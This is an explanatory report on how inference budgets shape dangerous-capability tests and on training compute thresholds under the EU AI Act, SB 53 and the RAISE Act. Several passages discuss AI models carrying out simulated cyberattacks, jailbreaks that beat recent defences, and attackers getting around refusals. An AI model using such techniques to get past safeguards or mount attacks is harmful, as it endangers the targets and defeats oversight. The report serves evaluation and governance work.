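Projecting from cheaper runs saves money but adds errors, and AISI lists whether such forecasts can work for long agent runs as an open question. An evaluator who recorded only complete successes on the simulated network attack, in runs of up to 10 million tokens, would have projected no successes at any budget. Counting completed steps would give a better forecast because the model makes visible progress before it finishes. Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 22 of the 32 steps with 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder.

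Attackers can change their method as well as their budget. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent design throughout, and describe their results as a lower bound on what more elaborate methods could achieve. *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* (2026) cites an example from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Attacks designed around each defence beat 12 recent defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the original tests had shown failure rates near zero. Extrapolating from those tests would not have predicted this, because the new attacks were better, not just more numerous.

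#### What is cheap as well as what is possible

A result at a very high budget can also hide an important difference between models. Two models might both complete an attack for $10,000, but if one can also do it for $50, far more people could afford the attack. McFadyen and colleagues recommend measuring both ends of the curve for this reason. The high end shows what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the low end shows how accessible the ability is.

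Falling prices give people with small budgets abilities that once required large ones. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the cost of running evaluations fell about 73-fold a year on one widely used index. If the price of the $10,000 attack fell that fast, it would cost about $140 a year later. One index is weak evidence about cyberattacks, but even a tenfold annual fall would soon make a high-budget attack affordable for ordinary criminals. An expensive success in a test is therefore an early warning, as long as the evaluator publishes what it cost.

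### What developers and evaluators disclose

Developers usually publish their danger tests in a system card or safety report released with the model. The cases below show how much the details of a compute budget can affect the interpretation of a result.

#### Attempts in Anthropic's cyber tests

*Section 3*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test built from bugs in the Firefox browser. The model had to turn crashes from 50 categories into working attacks, with five trials per category, or 250 in all. If it failed all five trials in a category, the 95 percent upper bound on its pass rate there would still be 45 percent. The design is therefore good for estimating an average over categories, but much less useful for estimating the risk from an attacker who picks one category and tries a thousand times.

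The same card includes results on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 at pass@1, up from 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. With so many tasks the average is precise, but it can't show how much repeated attempts would raise the score, because that depends on how the pass rate varies between tasks.

#### A corrected token limit

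On 3 June 2026, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, six days after publication. One section had given "a 1M token limit" for a test that had used "an unlimited token budget". The section covered general capabilities, not danger tests, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. But the error changes what can be concluded from the score, and readers could not have spotted it from the score alone. A model that fails with a limit of 1 million tokens may have run out of tokens, so a failure with no limit is better evidence that it couldn't do the task.

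#### A separate report for a high-compute mode

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* assesses a high-compute mode of the Muse Spark model separately from the ordinary one. This mode coordinates several agents and reasons for longer, and the report focuses on the risks this adds to those of the base model. Treating the extra compute as a change that needs its own risk assessment is close to what Brown and Cerruti ask for. However, the report covers only the high-compute mode that Meta built, and an outsider could run the base model for longer or build a different team of agents.

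Meta also includes appendices on test configurations, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and on how often the model refused or hit an error in cyber tests. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked, not that the model lacked the ability. If a model refuses 200 of 500 attempts and fails the other 300, the upper bound on its pass rate when it does try is 1 percent, rather than the 0.6 percent calculated from all 500 attempts. The 1 percent bound would apply to an attacker who found a way around the refusals.

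#### Two versions under one name

AISI plots how far models get in its simulated attacks as they use more tokens, up to 100 million, so readers can see what a smaller budget would have achieved. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, models an attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder reported that no model, including Mythos Preview, had solved it. McFadyen and colleagues note that a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested later, was the first model to complete both simulations. Someone who knew only the model's name and the token budget couldn't have told which result applied.

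### What a report should state

Cerruti recommends labelling each safety claim with the conditions under which it holds. For a dangerous-capability test, a useful label would include:

- the attacker the test represents, and whether that attacker wants one particular target, any target or as many as possible;
- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the token, time and cost limits for each attempt, and the amounts the runs actually used;
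- the number of attempts at each item, with refusals, errors and runs that hit a limit counted separately;
- what feedback the model got, and how the evaluator chose the answer that counted;
- the score at several budgets, and whether it was still rising at the largest;
- for any item the model never solved, the upper bound on its pass rate;
- for any projection, the largest budget tested, the method and its record on earlier forecasts.

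Most of these details are already in the evaluator's logs, so publishing them takes little work compared with running the test. Scores at several budgets also take almost no extra work, because an evaluator can calculate them from the long runs.

Suppose a developer reports that its model "failed to complete the network attack". With the label, the developer might instead report that the final version of the model, with safeguards off, made 500 attempts at one network, each with a limit of 50 million tokens and an average cost of $10. The model refused eight times and failed the other 492 attempts. Of those failures, 130 reached the token limit, and the number of steps completed was still rising at that point. The upper bound on the model's pass rate is 0.6 percent per attempt, so an attacker who spent $1,000 on 100 similar attempts could have up to a 46 percent chance of success. An attacker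 who allowed 200 million tokens per attempt might do better, and the test gives no upper limit for that case.

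## Compute thresholds in law and company policy

Lawmakers have to decide which models need dangerous-capability tests before anyone has run the tests. Several laws base that decision on the amount of compute used in training. A training compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, usually written as a power of ten. A developer that uses more operations than that to train a model takes on extra duties.

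The case for these thresholds rests on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord (2025) explains that a threshold lets regulators single out a handful of systems with especially significant or uncertain abilities and leave most models alone. Developers can also estimate training compute before training starts, because they have to reserve the hardware in advance. Training compute doesn't depend on how anyone later uses the model, whereas a test score changes with the inference budget and how it is divided.

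The European Commission uses a lower training compute threshold, $10^{23}$ operations, to help decide which models count as general-purpose. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most appropriate one at present, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

### What counts as training compute

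The EU AI Act sets its main threshold at $10^{25}$ operations. Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, and protect the model against cyberattacks. It may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

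The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the figure. For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, it is roughly

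$$C\approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about $9\times10^{24}$ operations, just under the line. The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent, so a model with a reported figure of $0.8\times10^{25}$ could really be slightly over it.

The table shows how the EU rules treat different uses of compute.

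| Use of compute | Counts towards the EU threshold |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model that the new model learns from (distillation) | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
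| Evaluations | No |
| Running the finished model for users | No |

Generated training data can add a lot to the compute total. Generating a token takes about $2P$ operations, a third of what it takes to train on one. Suppose the developer in the example gets 5 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens from a model of the same size, and keeps only a tenth of what that model generates. It has to generate 50 trillion tokens, which takes $10^{25}$ operations and brings the total to $1.9\times10^{25}$. If the developer made the generated data public, the total would fall back below the threshold. Industry lobbyists objected to counting generated data at all, arguing that developers can't isolate the compute used to generate the portion that ends up in the final training set.

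California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a higher threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The definition doesn't mention generated training data, so it is less clear than in the EU whether the compute used to generate it counts.

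The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

All three laws count some work done after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, but none counts the compute that people spend running a finished model.

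### Ord's challenge to training thresholds

Ord argues that this omission could let powerful systems stay below the thresholds. In his example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with $10^{27}$. The first model would be below all three legal thresholds, even though the model it matches was trained with ten times the compute of the highest threshold.

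Nobody would pay 10,000 times the usual price for every query, so Ord expects the threat to come first from someone who scales up inference by a very large factor, perhaps 100,000, on a small number of important tasks. He also argues that a thief who wants to run a business on a stolen model still has to pay for all the inference, so the theft saves less money. But a thief who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon can concentrate the inference budget on the few tasks that need high performance, and inference scaling makes more models good enough for that.

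Cheap improvements to a finished model can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that some raise performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1 percent of the original training cost. If cost is proportional to compute, a developer could add less than $10^{22}$ operations to a model trained with $10^{24}$ and make it perform like one trained with up to $2\times10^{25}$.

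Ord doesn't conclude that regulators should drop training thresholds. Models with more training compute also benefit from inference scaling, and current methods often plateau no matter how much more is spent. His position also seems to have softened. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), the first version of the work, he thought inference scaling might "derail" governance through training thresholds. By October he wrote that it could "potentially undermine" it.

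The seriousness of the problem depends on how much extra inference compute is needed to make up for a given reduction in training compute. In Ord's example, using 10,000 times as much inference compute makes up for a 1,000-fold reduction in training compute, or about 22 times as much inference compute for each tenfold reduction in training.

### Early estimates of the exchange rate

Ord's figures draw on *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a study from before reasoning models existed. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted curves to published results for several techniques. The table gives the largest trade they found for three techniques that use more inference.

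| Technique | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Searching more moves ahead in Hex, a board game | 40 times | 40 times |
| Many attempts at a programming task, with only ten submitted | 10 times | 28 times |
| Many attempts at a programming task, all of them checked | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

For most language tasks, they expected that using 10 to 100 times the inference compute could cut training compute by a factor of ten. Much larger savings seemed possible only for tasks where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do no harm. For those tasks, they expected 100,000 to a million times the inference compute to cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

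Ord's example therefore seems to underestimate the inference compute required. On these estimates, a 1,000-fold saving is possible only for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and it would take roughly 100,000 times the inference compute. That is still affordable for a single task, since one that normally costs a cent would cost $1,000.

Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the largest trade because they extended the fitted curve over twice the range of their data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. Villalobos and Atkinson also had too little data to estimate a rate for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Chain of thought has since become the main way to use inference compute.

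A company that serves millions of users has a strong incentive to keep inference cheap, so the public version of a model will tend to use little compute per query. The company itself, or a few customers, can run the same model with far more. A regulator who tested only the public settings would miss what the model can do with the extra compute.

### Checking the factor of 25

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, returned to the exchange rate in August 2026. The team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, and he wanted to know whether developers could get around it by scaling inference. His conclusions are not necessarily MIRI's.

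He combined test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He grouped the results by training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70 percent, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million.

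Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap between 111,300 and 1.6 million as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25. But the ratio is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, and he doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Both factors also count tokens, and a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, compute per inference step grows with the square root of training compute. Ten times the training compute therefore means about 3.2 times as many operations per token, so generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would take only about 4.5 times the operations, and 25 times as many tokens about 8 times. The correction can be smaller, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. Either way, substituting inference for training may take less compute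 than the factor of 25 suggests.

The token counts cover all 198 questions in the benchmark. If each model answered each question once, the larger models used about 560 tokens per question and the smaller ones about 8,100. The larger models were therefore probably giving short answers while the smaller ones reasoned at length, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when both can reason for millions of tokens.

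Another problem is that the ten best scores in each group come from different models, some newer than others. If the best small models are newer and better trained, some of the apparent benefit of extra tokens comes from better training methods, and the true exchange rate is higher than 14. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

Ruiloba Portilla considers his figure consistent with the range from Villalobos and Atkinson, and it is very close to their factor of 28 for programming tasks. That match is weak support because their figure comes from generating many programs and submitting the best ten, while his analysis excludes repeated attempts.

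#### Plateaus and larger models

Two other findings support keeping training thresholds. Scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. If both hold generally, training compute limits what inference compute can add.

The plateau is less certain than it looks, partly because each point on the curve averages different models. A fall at high token counts therefore doesn't show that any one model stops improving with more tokens. The fall may only occur because some weak models produce long answers. The benchmarks also consist mostly of questions with short answers, and scores on the longer agent tasks discussed earlier were often still rising at tens of millions of tokens. Even in Ruiloba Portilla's data, the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time.

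The two gpt-oss models give a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the task. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. These comparisons use only two effort settings per model.

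Ruiloba Portilla's evidence suggests that inference replaces training less effectively on harder and longer tasks, though he concludes the opposite. If the larger model gains more from each extra token on hard tasks, the smaller one falls further behind as both use more tokens. Training compute would then be most useful as a sign of capability on hard tasks.

### A pool of 1,000 item budgets

All of these exchange rates are averages over a suite, and how they apply to a particular user depends on how that user divides the budget. Suppose, for illustration, that a suite has 1,000 items and the factor of 25 holds for every one. On any item, the smaller model then needs 25 times the ordinary budget to match the larger model's performance with the ordinary budget.

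To match the larger model on the whole suite, the smaller one would need 25,000 ordinary item budgets. With a pool worth 1,000, it draws level on

$$\frac{1000}{25}=40$$

items and has nothing left for the other 960. A firm that needs all 1,000 items done would find the smaller model a poor substitute. An attacker who needs only one of them can match the larger model with 25 item budgets, a fortieth of the pool.

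That attacker could also use a much smaller model. If each tenfold cut in training compute can be offset by using 25 times more inference compute, spending all 1,000 item budgets on one item makes up for about 140 times less training compute. A model trained with $7\times10^{22}$ operations would then match a model trained with $10^{25}$ on the chosen item, though plateaus make it doubtful that this ratio would hold over such a large gap.

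In reality the factor varies between items, and an average can be badly wrong for any one of them. Suppose the larger model solves every item in a suite half the time with one attempt. The smaller model has a pass rate of 10 percent on half the items and 1 percent on the rest, and a perfect verifier checks its attempts. The number of attempts $k$ it needs to match the larger model on an item with pass rate $p$ satisfies

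$$1-(1-p)^k=\frac{1}{2}.$$

| What the smaller model has to match | Attempts needed per item |
|---|---|
| The larger model's result on an item with $p=10\%$ | 7 |
| The larger model's average score on the suite | 18 |
| The larger model's result on an item with $p=1\%$ | 69 |

A regulator who measured the whole suite would estimate that the smaller model needs about 18 attempts to match one attempt by the larger model. One of the easier items would take only about 40% as many attempts as that, and one of the harder items nearly four times as many. If the smaller model has no chance of solving an item, no number of attempts will be enough. A regulator can't determine from the suite average which of these cases applies to the one dangerous task of concern.

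### Capability thresholds without a budget

AI companies also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. Companies test for these abilities directly, so they don't need a proxy. But the test results depend on the inference budget, so the budget can affect whether a model is found to have reached a threshold.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Under the framework, evaluators should approximate what the expected attacker could get out of the model, using its strongest settings and the best available supporting software. This favours large budgets, but the framework gives no number of tokens, dollars or attempts.

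Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, evaluators were also supposed to consider the resources of a realistic attacker, such as supporting software and fine-tuning, but the policy didn't specify an amount. Anthropic did commit to a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

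The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act, deals with inference more directly. Ord notes that it requires developers to account for inference compute. Its elicitation rules list test-time compute among the things evaluators should adapt, and they require tests to match what realistic misusers could achieve. Under the Code, companies should also give evaluators enough compute for long runs and repeated runs, but the Code doesn't define how much is enough.

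Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign.

If a threshold doesn't specify a compute budget, the same model can fall above or below it. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model can reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. AISI's time-horizon estimates, described earlier, would put a frontier model below the threshold with 2.5 million tokens per task and above it with 50 million. A company that tested with the smaller budget might not be breaking any explicit rule, but it would struggle to argue that a realistic attacker would use so few tokens, since runs with the larger budget cost so little.

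How a test divides its compute budget also affects what it can detect. One of OpenAI's descriptions of its Critical cybersecurity level refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. A test that spreads its budget over many targets suits that description but could miss a model that can break into one such system when given the whole budget.

### Where to put a training threshold

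Ord and Ruiloba Portilla both favour keeping training compute as a first filter, which leaves the question of where to set the threshold. The filter only selects models for closer examination, so it can make some errors that would be unacceptable in a final judgement.

Inference scaling is a reason to lower the threshold. If users can make up for a factor of ten in training compute by using more inference compute, a regulator who wants to examine every model that can perform like a $10^{25}$ model on some task should start at $10^{24}$. Bertuzzi (2025), however, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were on course to pass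 $10^{25}$ within months and the Commission had not committed to an update.

The AI Act's definitions give some support to a higher threshold. They define high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the frontier advances. But a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous when a better model exists. A threshold that follows the frontier is suited to finding new and uncertain abilities, but a fixed or falling one is more suitable for finding models that can do a particular kind of harm.

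Ord suggests a rule that would cover every model above $10^{26}$ operations of pre-training, as well as models above a lower threshold, such as $10^{24}$, if their developers trained them to use large amounts of inference compute. He admits that this would be less clear than a single threshold. It may also have little advantage over simply using the lower threshold, because so many developers now train their models to reason at length.

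### Thresholds at a stated spend

A capability threshold would be much clearer if it included a budget. For example, a company could add safeguards once a model completes a given attack in at least 10 percent of runs, with each run allowed to cost up to $10,000. The company would also have to state which kind of attacker the threshold is meant for.

Ord favours capability tests that assume a large inference budget. He believes the EU could use them to identify models of concern under the AI Act as it stands, because Article 51 allows the Commission to designate models by capability. California couldn't use them this way under SB 53.

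If token prices fall, a threshold with a fixed dollar limit gets stricter, because the same $10,000 buys longer runs. A fixed token limit stays the same even when the attack becomes affordable to far more people.

Falling prices are also a reason to test again. The earlier estimate that the cost of running evaluations falls 73-fold a year is the median over several levels of performance. Ruiloba Portilla also calculated an average that gives more weight to the more precise estimates. It was 32,000-fold, mainly because of o1, an early and very expensive reasoning model, and dropped to 27-fold when he left out the performance level o1 affected. At 27- to 73-fold a year, the cost falls tenfold about every six to eight months.

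Much of that fall comes from new models that do the same work more cheaply, so retesting old models would catch only part of the change. Evaluators would also need to test small, cheap new models, including those below the training threshold. EU law already provides a basis for retesting models above the threshold, because the duty to assess systemic risk lasts for a model's whole life.

### Reporting large inference runs

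Governments could also require reports of very large inference runs, as they do for training. But a dangerous run may use far less compute than training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, generating a token takes about $2\times10^{11}$ operations, ignoring the extra compute needed for long contexts. A run of 50 million tokens therefore takes about $10^{19}$ operations, a millionth of the EU training threshold of $10^{25}$. A run would have to generate about 50 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

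A reporting threshold low enough to catch one dangerous run would also catch many ordinary customers, such as a firm working through its backlog of software bugs. The total number of operations can be the same whether a pool is spread over thousands of harmless items or concentrated on one target. Ord adds that people can spread inference over many data centres, which makes it harder to monitor than training. Someone running an open model on their own hardware would have no provider to report them.

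Reporting is more practical for developers' own runs, which can be very large when they produce training data. Ord describes how a developer might use inference to improve a model repeatedly by letting it reason at length, training a new model to give equally good answers without the extra reasoning, and repeating the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It reached an estimated rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best human players, and still played at a professional level without search. Ord is unsure whether the method would work as well for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place, since inference is getting cheaper and developers are building smaller models, but he can't tell from his data whether any company is doing it.

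In the EU, a developer that did this with private data would have to count the inference compute towards the training threshold. Ord worries that the public might not find out, because he reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only once a company places the model on the EU market. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. Ord would require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.
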